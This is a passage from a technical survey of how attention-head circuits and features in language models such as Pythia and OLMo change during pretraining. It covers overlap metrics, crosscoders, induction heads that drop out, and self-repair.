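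The overlap is also one third if the mechanism starts with only head 6.4 and heads 9.2 and 10.3 join later. But precision is then 1 and recall one third, because the model has gained heads without losing any. Xu found overlaps of about a third in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, although OLMo only gained heads while the other two also lost some.

High recall early in training helps someone who wants to find the final heads with little compute. But the early circuit may also contain many heads that will drop out, so high recall alone doesn't make it a good guide to the final circuit.

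An overlap of one third is high for small sets of heads but not for large ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and two random pairs would almost never share a head. Two random sets of 72 heads would share about 36, which gives an overlap of 36/108, or one third, by chance. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares 200 circuits for different facts in GPT-2 Large with random sets of the same sizes, and finds substantially more overlap among the real circuits.

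The result also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Suppose a circuit has ten heads, and one is replaced between each checkpoint and the next. Neighbouring checkpoints then share nine of the eleven heads that appear in either, an overlap of 0.82, yet after ten such changes none of the original heads may be left. Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one as well as with earlier ones, which guards against missing such gradual change. They also smoothed some of their scores by averaging each with the one before. This makes long trends easier to see, but a sudden fall from 0.8 to 0.2 first appears as a fall to 0.5.

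### Tracing backward and searching afresh

To get the early set of heads, researchers can either take the heads they found at the final checkpoint and trace them backward, or search all the heads again at every checkpoint. The invented scores below show the difference. A head passes if it scores at least 50.

| Head | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 160 | 70 | 3 |
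| 6.4 | 150 | 155 | 160 |
| 9.2 | 2 | 40 | 110 |

Someone who traces backward from 300 billion tokens starts with heads 6.4 and 9.2, because those pass at that checkpoint. They find that only one of the two passed at 10 billion tokens and conclude that the circuit grew from one head to two. But they never measure head 5.1, which had the highest score at 10 billion. Adding more checkpoints wouldn't help, because they would still measure only heads 6.4 and 9.2. A fresh search at each checkpoint finds two heads every time and shows that one of them was replaced.

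Backward tracing is still the right method for finding out when a particular head began to perform its function. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used it on head 8.9 in Pythia 160M, which lowers the score of the repeated name in the IOI task. They chose this head because ablating it at the last checkpoint did the most damage. The head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. This shows when the head's function emerged but doesn't explain what the rest of the model was doing at step 2,000, when it scored the wrong name higher. To investigate that, Dahiya and Blondin ran a new search at the early checkpoint for heads that made the answer worse.

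Algorithms raise the same problem. Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia 160M performs the IOI task at the end of training, then measured how much each step of that algorithm contributed at earlier checkpoints. For example, they divided the drop in logit difference from ablating the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers by the drop from ablating everything that feeds into the name movers. Drops of 1.5 and 2 would give a ratio of 75%.

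A steady ratio is good evidence that an algorithm persists, even if different heads take over its steps. But Tigges and colleagues measured it only at checkpoints where the circuit already contained every type of head, so their result doesn't rule out that the model used a different algorithm earlier.

Even a fresh search finds only what its test measures. Xu's test for induction heads looks for attention to the token that should come next, which is the last step of the mechanism. In OLMoE, head 3.15 does an earlier step, finding the previous occurrence of the current token, and it did not pass the test at any checkpoint. When Xu ablated it at the end of training, accuracy on the random sequences fell by 3.2 percentage points, a large drop from a baseline of only 4–5%. Ablating random heads in the same layer lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points. A head can fail the test for induction heads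 and still matter for induction, so researchers should ablate a head before they report that it has left a circuit.

### Moving weights from one checkpoint to another

Researchers can also test directly whether a part from one checkpoint works in another. Dahiya and Blondin copied the weights of head 8.9 from the last checkpoint of Pythia 160M into the same head at step 2,000. These included the weights that determine where the head attends (query and key) and those that determine what it writes (value and output). They left the rest of the step 2,000 model unchanged.

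Patching in an activation from the late model would give the early model an already computed result, whereas a transplanted head still depends on the early model for its input. If the early model's answers improve after the transplant, the rest of the model was already providing at least some of what the head needs, and the head's later training contributed to the improvement. In three sizes of Pythia, such transplants closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

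A successful transplant shows that changing one head is enough to produce an improvement. It doesn't show that this change caused the model's improvement during training, because other components changed over the same steps and their changes might have been enough without the head. As Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge, it also doesn't show why the head developed its function when it did. Researchers would have to intervene during training to find that out.

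A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the transplanted part may work well only with the components it trained with. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes transplants of seven-layer blocks from eight training stages of an OLMo model into a fixed pretrained host. The host was then tested on 87 mathematics problems. It solved an average of 42.3 with layers 24–30 from step 8,000, but only 12.3 with the same layers from the end of training.

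The donor model itself got better at mathematics between step 12,000 and the end, going from 63 to 85 correct answers out of 120 on one set of competition problems. Its late layers had probably come to rely on other parts of the donor that the host lacked. The result also depended on which layers the blocks came from. With blocks from layers 8–14, the number of problems solved fell only from a peak of 47.3 to 41.7.

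The best evidence that a mechanism persists would be a transplant that works in both directions. If the early and late models can swap their versions of a head with little loss in performance on a task, the two versions are interchangeable on that task.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A single attention head may do several jobs. To study smaller units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a dictionary of features. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and only a few features are active on any one token.

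Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint makes the comparison unreliable, because dictionaries can differ even when the model doesn't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. 30% of the features recurred across seeds.

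In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. A feature from one dictionary had a close match in another about 75% of the time. At that rate, someone who compared two dictionaries of the same checkpoint would conclude that a quarter of its features had vanished. Features that rarely recurred had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. The dictionaries mostly differed in how they divided that region.

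A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. If *x*ₜ is the activation at checkpoint *t* on some token, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths, *f*, and uses it to rebuild the activation at every checkpoint:

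*f* = ReLU(Σₜ *E*ₜ*x*ₜ + *b*)

*x̂*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *b*ₜ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder *E*ₜ and decoder *D*ₜ are tables of weights that the crosscoder learns for each checkpoint, and *b* and *b*ₜ are learned constants. Training minimizes

Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ₜᵢ‖,

where *d*ₜᵢ is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t* and the double bars stand for length. The first part penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. If a feature is of no use at some checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. The length of *d*ₜᵢ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*.

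With a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same in two checkpoints if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes the same approach, so a feature keeps its place in the dictionary while its direction and strength change. In Trott's terms, a crosscoder tests for something close to functional correspondence, without requiring the configuration to match.

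A feature can be present without helping with a task, so Bayazit and colleagues also measured its indirect effect. Let *m* be the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right answer. The indirect effect is *m* with the feature set to zero, minus *m* in a normal run, so it is positive if the feature was helping. They estimated it with integrated gradients and then calculated the relative indirect effect,

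|IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|,

where the sum covers all the checkpoints in the comparison. A feature with indirect effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0 at three checkpoints gets scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. To check the measure, they ablated the ten most important features for each task one at a time. The scores agreed closely with the results, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. A score based on the lengths of the directions did less well, at 0.79 and 0.84.

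Bayazit and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" over "are" after "The farmer".

- **Pythia.** Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. At 1 billion tokens, important features responded to single words or fragments, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans". By 4 billion there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion there were features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Many features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at 286 billion, although accuracy was about the same.
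- **OLMo.** The shift from word fragments to grammatical categories was similar but took longer. More abstract features, such as one for plural nouns that describe jobs or skills, were still appearing up to 3 trillion tokens.
- **BLOOM.** This multilingual model had many features for single languages at 6 billion tokens, including one for main verbs in English. At 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more of their important features than at 55 billion, despite similar accuracy. Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement, shared fewer.

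The features behind a behaviour can change while accuracy stays flat. It is uncertain whether the algorithm also changed, because the crosscoders covered one layer and not the connections between layers. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand, using the text that activated them most, and chose checkpoints at which accuracy or activations had shifted.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used many more checkpoints, 32 each from Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Most of the features absent at the start began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens into training. For most features that existed both before and after this point, the direction after it was nearly perpendicular to the direction before it. These directions then rotated slowly for the rest of training. A head transplanted from a late checkpoint into one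 from before step 1,000 might therefore read from directions that the early model doesn't use.

In Pythia 160M, most new features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, which can be present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints at most. But 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, so the share of checkpoints with a feature is a poor measure of how much of training the feature was present for.

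Crosscoders can show changes that didn't happen in the model. If a feature becomes active on a slightly different set of tokens, the crosscoder may represent the early and late versions as two features, so that one seems to disappear and another to form. Ge and colleagues saw this in rare cases, among very active features. The features a crosscoder finds may also depend on its random seed. Bayazit and colleagues used three seeds and reconstructed the activations about equally well with each, but this doesn't establish that the same features recur.

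### Changes that come from the measurement

A cut-off can make a trivial difference in score look like a head joining or leaving the circuit. If the cut-off is 50, a head that scores 52 at one checkpoint and 48 at the next counts as having left. Xu repeated the comparison of early and final induction heads with cut-offs from 30 to 100, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the finding that membership changes doesn't depend on the cut-off of 50.

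Xu also checked whether one cut-off works throughout training by scoring the heads of Pythia 1B on attention to a random position instead of the right one. At each of five checkpoints, 99% of these scores were below about 2. But the highest scores at the five checkpoints ranged from 7 to 767, so a single high score can occur by chance.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can hide the order in which heads form, and a head that forms and disappears within one gap won't appear in any checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also used a separately trained Pythia 160M, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the change they were studying. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850 in this run and at step 2,000 in the official one, so the more precise dates from the separate run don't apply to the official run.

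Circuits from checkpoints that perform near chance are usually meaningless, as Tigges and colleagues warn about their own early results. If the average logit difference is 0.05, a circuit needs to reach only 0.04 to keep 80% of the performance, and many unrelated sets of edges could do that. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), Pythia 1.4B was at chance on the task at all six checkpoints tested, so the results for that model gave no information about the order in which the circuit's parts form.

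In the same work, the effect of the duplicate-token heads in OLMo 2 7B changed direction during training. Ablating them in early checkpoints made the model more likely to output a label on prompts where no label repeated, but ablating them at the end of training made it less likely. EAP-IG ranks edges by absolute size, and the relative indirect effect also ignores the sign, so either measure could give a component the same importance at two checkpoints even if it helps at one and does harm at the other.

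Finally, several different circuits can fit the same model equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a repeated sequence. They searched separately with rare and common tokens, and repeated each search three times. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different edges. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens returned different circuits. Yet the edges found with one group also worked on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

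The method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. Using the same procedure, they found that those circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Researchers who compare checkpoints should run the circuit search several times at each one. If two searches at the same checkpoint overlap by 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 between checkpoints is little evidence of change. Researchers can also test whether the edges found at 20 billion training tokens still reproduce the behaviour at 300 billion. If they do, a new search that returns different edges is weak evidence that the mechanism changed. This test should keep only the exact edges found earlier. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, which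 would make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

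## When the function stays and the heads that perform it change

In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 starts to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of pretraining. At about 30 billion tokens it suddenly stops, yet the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in the IOI sentence. Tigges and colleagues found this apparent case of turnover in the first broad study of how circuits change while language models train.

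They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens on four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- choosing "he" over "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 (the greater-than task)
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell by much. Only the smallest model declined markedly, and only on the last task. The behavior of individual heads was less stable. To test for name movers, Tigges and colleagues passed the model's early representation of a name through a head's output weights, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Head 4.6 did well on this test for only about a tenth of the training run.

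Something similar happened with successor heads, which make the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and help with the greater-than task. Head 5.9 was the main successor head in Pythia 160M until late in training, when its score fell and the score of head 11.0 rose. The timing suggests that head 11.0 took over from head 5.9, but the evidence is only that the two scores moved in opposite directions. It doesn't include ablations of both heads before and after the change.

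### Whether the IOI algorithm stayed the same

When the heads change, the algorithm may change too. Tigges and colleagues checked this for IOI with the ratios described earlier, which measure how much of each step came from the expected types of head. In Pythia, induction heads and, in the larger models, duplicate-token heads first pass information to the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads then send a signal to the name movers. In the last step, the name movers raise the score for "Mary" while copy-suppression heads lower the score for "John".

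The ratio for the step that writes the answer stayed above 70%, and the other ratios were generally above 50%. In Pythia 160M, the researchers measured every checkpoint after the circuit had formed and saw no sharp shift when individual heads changed roles. In larger models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they measured about a third of the checkpoints and also saw none.

This is good evidence that the same types of head kept producing most of the effect at each step. If heads of some unknown type had taken over a step, its ratio would have dropped. The claim that the algorithm stayed the same is stronger, and the measures would miss some changes to it. The ratio for the last step combines name movers and copy-suppression heads and ignores the sign of their effects. Suppose name movers contribute 2 to the logit difference, copy-suppression heads 1, and unclassified heads 1. The ratio is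 75%. If the model later relies mainly on lowering "John", so that name movers contribute 1 and copy-suppression heads 2, the ratio is still 75%.

The measures also come from the circuit in the finished model, so they show how closely earlier checkpoints resemble it. They leave out anything else an earlier checkpoint was doing, which could account for up to half of a step. Tigges and colleagues applied them only to IOI, and only once every type of head was present. The successor heads changed in a different task, whose algorithm the team did not track. The team warns that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

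### Agreement: the same neurons, different heads

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked more closely at subject–verb agreement. They used Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. Their sentences had a second noun between the subject and the verb. For example, "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is". They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both "key" and "keys".

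All the models learned the task by step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. Median accuracy in the ten smaller runs was 96.9% at that step and 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia 1B went from 99.0% to 94.8%. The average preference for the right verb, which Yao and colleagues call the agreement gap, hardly changed.

They measured the importance of each head in two ways. If *G* is the normal agreement gap, *G*ₐ the gap after replacing the head's output with its average, and *G*ₛ the gap after inserting the head's output from the sentence with the other subject, then

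necessity = (*G* − *G*ₐ) / *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G*ₛ) / (*G* − *G*′),

where *G*′ is the gap when the whole sentence has the other subject. At the end of training, *G* is 3.48 in Pythia 1B. Replacing the output of head 13.7 with its average lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Inserting its output from the other sentence lowers the gap to −1.25. Since *G*′ is −3.48, the head's sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%.

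At step 2,000, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000 (about 38 billion tokens), head 13.7 had become the most important, and it stayed so to the end, with head 15.2 as a weaker second route. The leading heads often changed in the smaller models too. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end, although a change in a minor third head is enough to fail this test.

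The neurons (single units inside an MLP) that process the subject were much more stable. In Pythia 1B at step 18,000, a set of 21 neurons at the subject was enough to reach 50% on both measures. All 21 were among the 42 neurons in the corresponding set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues used path patching to find which head these neurons worked through. Early on they fed head 15.7. As head 13.7 became important, neurons in the layers before it began to feed both heads, and by the end most were aligned with head 13.7. So part of the circuit persisted while another part changed. At the end, a circuit of head 13.7 and 18 neurons, ten of them at the subject, reached 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency, but that circuit has the wrong head for step 2,000.

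*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Some heads mattered early in pretraining and then lost influence, while others, sometimes in the same layer, came to carry the information.

### Induction heads that drop out

Olsson and colleagues identified when induction heads form during training, and later accounts often treat the heads as permanent from then on. Xu tested this by running the random-token test described earlier on every head of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten checkpoints per model. The table compares the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end of training.

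| Model | Heads at formation | Lost by the end | Gained by the end | Heads at the end | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Some of the heads that dropped out in Pythia and OLMoE had been among the strongest. In OLMoE, head 7.15 had the highest score of all at formation, 165 times the baseline attention, and ended at 3. Head 6.1 fell from 156 to 1. These drops are far too large to be accidents of the cut-off at 50. In the other direction, head 9.8 in OLMoE rose from 25 to 165, and head 7.0 in Pythia 1B, which did not pass at formation, reached 113. The last addition in OLMo, head 12.8, is less convincing because it ended at 56, just above the cut-off.

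Most of the final heads nonetheless passed the test early, two of the three in Pythia by 6 billion tokens and two of the three in OLMo by 10 billion. Someone who searched Pythia at 6 billion tokens would have found those two and three others that later dropped out, and could not have told from that checkpoint which would last.

### Two fates of a former induction head

To test whether the heads that dropped out still helped with induction, Xu set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was the right token in the random sequences. For comparison, Xu did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

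| Heads ablated | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: heads that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: final induction heads | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: head 6.1 alone | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: head 10.2 alone | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

In Pythia, the three heads that dropped out were important for induction when it formed but made no difference by the end of training. In OLMoE, the heads that dropped out still mattered as a group. Xu attributed this difference to what each head did after dropping out.

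All three former induction heads in Pythia became attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no relevant information to retrieve must still attend to some token, often the first. Head 10.2 in OLMoE also became a sink, and ablating it did no more damage than ablating random heads.

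Of the heads that stopped passing the induction test in OLMoE, the two strongest, 7.15 and 6.1, became duplicate-token heads. Like head 3.15, described earlier, they now do the first part of induction instead of the last. Head 6.1 was still part of the circuit at the end of training, when ablating it lowered performance by 3.1 points, 5.5 standard deviations below the average for random heads in its layer.

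A former induction head's new role explains the results better than the difference in architecture does, because one such head in OLMoE was inert and another was not. Pythia is a dense model, in which every token goes through the same MLPs, and OLMoE is a mixture of experts. That difference would have been an obvious explanation if Xu had compared only the two group results.

The finding that former induction heads become sinks also needs a baseline. By the end of training, 58% of all heads in Pythia 1B were sinks. If each of three heads independently had a 58% chance of becoming a sink, all three would become sinks about one time in five. The result therefore gives little reason to think that induction heads are especially likely to become sinks.

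Attention scores can also mislead by making a head seem to lose its function while its effect is growing. Dahiya and Blondin traced a head in Pythia 410M that suppresses the repeated name in the IOI task. Its attention to the second mention of that name fell from 72% at step 3,000 to 34% at the end of training, while the measured strength of its output against the name grew more than eightfold.

### How far Xu's ablations can be trusted

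The final accuracy on the random sequences, about 4–5%, is far above chance, since the right token was one of nearly 10,000, but it means an ablation can lower accuracy by only 4–5 points at most. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that dropped out lowered it by 4.0 points and ablating the late joiners lowered it by 4.3, so either ablation removed nearly all of the accuracy. This makes sense if the two groups perform successive steps, since losing either step would break the mechanism, but we can't tell from these numbers which group matters more. Xu used between four and eight random comparisons for each result at the end of training, because a single one could move accuracy by several points.

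The low final accuracy also raises a question about whether the function stayed the same. An ablation cannot remove 10 points from a model that scores less than 10%, so both Pythia and OLMoE must have scored at least 10% at formation. By this measure, the models became worse at copying from random text while the heads changed. On real text, they may have improved by also using other cues. But Xu's results support the claim that induction heads are present throughout better than the claim that the model performs induction equally well throughout.

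Xu set the heads' outputs to zero, a method that Wang and colleagues had found noisy in GPT-2 small. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so which heads dropped out may depend on the random seed. Induction heads became duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE, and one model is not enough to tell whether this was due to its design, its training text or chance. The exchange of heads itself is the more secure finding because it occurred in two separately trained models.

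### Attention sinks only accumulate

Xu ran the same search for attention sinks and got a very different result. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head that had become a sink stopped being one. By contrast, 37 heads in OLMoE at first attended mainly to the current token, but 22 of them had stopped doing so by the end, and 29 others had started.

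In the two OLMo models, sinks also became common much later than induction heads. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion training tokens, but sinks did not make up half of its heads until 264 billion, 11.5 times as many. In OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion, a 21-fold difference. Xu concludes that the emergence of induction heads and the spread of sinks are separate transitions.

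The size of the gap depends on whether we date sinks from when they made up a tenth of all heads or half. By the lower threshold, sinks arrived in OLMoE at 41 billion tokens, only about twice as late as induction heads, which were present at 20 billion. Those induction heads may have formed well before then, since 20 billion is OLMoE's first public checkpoint. The case for two transitions is much stronger in OLMo, where sinks made up 7.4% of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at 264 billion, so both thresholds give the same date. In Pythia, the checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether sinks or induction heads came first.

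OLMo ended with the largest share of sinks, at 81%, yet its original induction head kept its function, so sinks can spread without displacing induction heads. Their spread does make "after induction heads form" a poor description of a stage in OLMo, because the phrase fits the model at both 50 billion and 300 billion tokens, even though most heads behave differently at those two points.

### From induction to function vectors

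Former induction heads can also take on a more abstract function. Many language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called few-shot learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for example, the model should continue with "slow". Certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, here something like "give the opposite". Researchers call this representation a function vector because adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

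Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. To score a head, they averaged its output over many prompts for one task. They then took prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer taught the task, and inserted the average. The head's score is

*P*(right answer, with the average inserted) − *P*(right answer, without it).

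A head with a high score can supply information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

In seven of the finished models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score included none of the top 2% by induction score, and in the others the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. Yet in most models the typical function-vector head still scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Many heads that finished as strong function-vector heads had started as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector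 scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no final induction head that had earlier been a function-vector head.

Timing partly explains this one-way pattern. Induction heads existed from step 1,000, but a function-vector head could become an induction head only after step 16,000, when function-vector heads had appeared. The study also traced back only the heads that scored highest at the end, so it doesn't measure what share of early induction heads became function-vector heads.

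The change matters because the two kinds of head contribute to different abilities. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell sharply. When they ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models of over a billion parameters fell about as much as when they ablated random heads. They also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a passage. On that measure, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Both results can hold because getting better at predicting a long text is a different ability from learning a task from ten examples.

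Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the heads that change. The first is that induction gives the model an early, simple way to use examples, which later develops into a more effective one in some heads. This fits the order of events, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never scored highly on induction. The second is that the heads that change perform both induction and the function-vector role. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided, even though they keep the earlier mechanism. But ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially harms the model's ability to use examples, so that ability doesn't depend on heads that combine the two.

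Disabling induction heads during training would test the first explanation. If function-vector heads still formed on time, induction would not be a necessary step. If the first explanation is right, few-shot learning would come to rely on a different algorithm, not only on different heads. The next section discusses this possibility.

These results also limit what Xu's ablations show. Xu tested former induction heads in Pythia 1B on sequences of random tokens, which contain no task to infer, so "inert" means only that the heads don't contribute to induction on such sequences. A head that attends to the first token there might still do something useful with a list of examples.

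### Factual recall in OLMo 7B

The studies so far mostly concern patterns within a prompt. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied facts that the model must have learned in training, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". It used 40 checkpoints of OLMo 7B between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and the final model at 2.7 trillion. Accuracy first reached 80% at about 105 billion tokens for facts about places, and at about 290 billion for facts with a person's name as the answer.

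For every token, Hakimi and colleagues traced back from the prediction and kept each component whose contribution passed a threshold. They sorted the attention heads by how widely each contributed. General heads were active across whole sentences, while others were active mainly on the names of things, on the answers to one type of question, or on the answers to single facts. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

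General heads were fairly stable. The heads tied to single facts changed most. The set at 838 billion tokens, with more than two thirds of the training run still to come, had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set. The final model had 99 such heads. If the earlier set was about as large, the two sets shared roughly 33 heads, or a third, whereas random sets of that size would share about 10.

Even this may overstate how many heads stopped helping with a fact. Hakimi and colleagues gave each head only its broadest role. If a head that helped to produce "Ottawa" began to contribute to whole sentences, they would reclassify it as general, even if it still helped to produce "Ottawa". Specialized heads did tend to move into broader roles. The low overlap therefore includes both heads that stopped helping with a fact and heads that took on additional roles.

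The MLPs seemed steadier than the heads, but the comparison is uneven. OLMo 7B has only 32 MLPs, one per layer, and each contains thousands of neurons, so an MLP will contribute to nearly every token even if the neurons responsible change. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they used a higher threshold for MLPs. They traced contributions without ablating anything, so they can't tell which of the active components the model needed.

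Heads don't always change this much. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks retrieval heads, which find a relevant item in a long text and copy it, while a pretrained model continues training on longer texts. Of the 30 strongest heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens. After that, neighbouring checkpoints shared over 93% of their strongest heads. Small changes between checkpoints can add up, but most of these heads were in place before this training began.

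### Self-repair

A model's answers can stay just as good after an important head stops doing its job. Tigges and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, but they did not test this.

There is good evidence for self-repair within a single run of a model whose weights are fixed. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small, described earlier, were an early example. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families, on ordinary text as well as special test sentences. The other components did not fully restore what the ablated head had contributed. The repair was also erratic, and on some prompts the compensation was larger than the loss.

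Some of the compensation occurs because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits. Removing a head can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, changes in the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the damage. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and copy-suppression heads and the final rescaling supplied the rest.

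Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair needs no switch from one state to another. They varied the signal from an important component by degrees. At λ = 1 it has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer favours either answer, and at λ = −1 it favours the wrong one. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

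*E* = *a* + γλ.

When γ is negative, the later component counteracts the signal. With *a* = 0.5 and γ = −1, for example, it contributes −0.5 in normal operation, so it slightly opposes the right answer. When an ablation removes the signal, it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same formula in both cases, but the ablation makes it look like a backup that has switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this mainly on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the results at settings between them, typically to within 9% of a component's range. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The result may not extend to every kind of backup, because most of the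 evidence comes from one kind of question and they selected the components in the four models because their output weights were linked to words such as "true" and "false".

Heads that counteract another head could also reduce the effect of losing it during training. If head 4.6 weakened over a few thousand steps, the heads that had counteracted it would do so less, without any change to their own weights. The logit difference would then fall by less than head 4.6's own contribution. But this would not explain why another head takes on a new function, as head 11.0 did when its successor score rose, because that requires a change in the head's own weights.

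Such a change might start with backup heads, which are easy to miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from ablating each one alone. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 94% when the paper instead ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the three main name movers were removed. A head that seems to join a circuit late in training may therefore have been a backup for some time, and ablating single heads at earlier checkpoints would probably not have revealed it.

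Behaviour can also stay stable without any repair. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so if one head gets worse at a useful job, the next steps will tend to strengthen other components that can do it. Alternatively, a new head may become good at the job first, leaving the old one free to change. The agreement circuit in Pythia 1B looks more like this second case, since neurons fed both heads for a time. The late-joining heads in OLMoE also look more like it, since they already contributed 1.7 points at formation, before they passed the induction test, although this early contribution would also fit a backup role.

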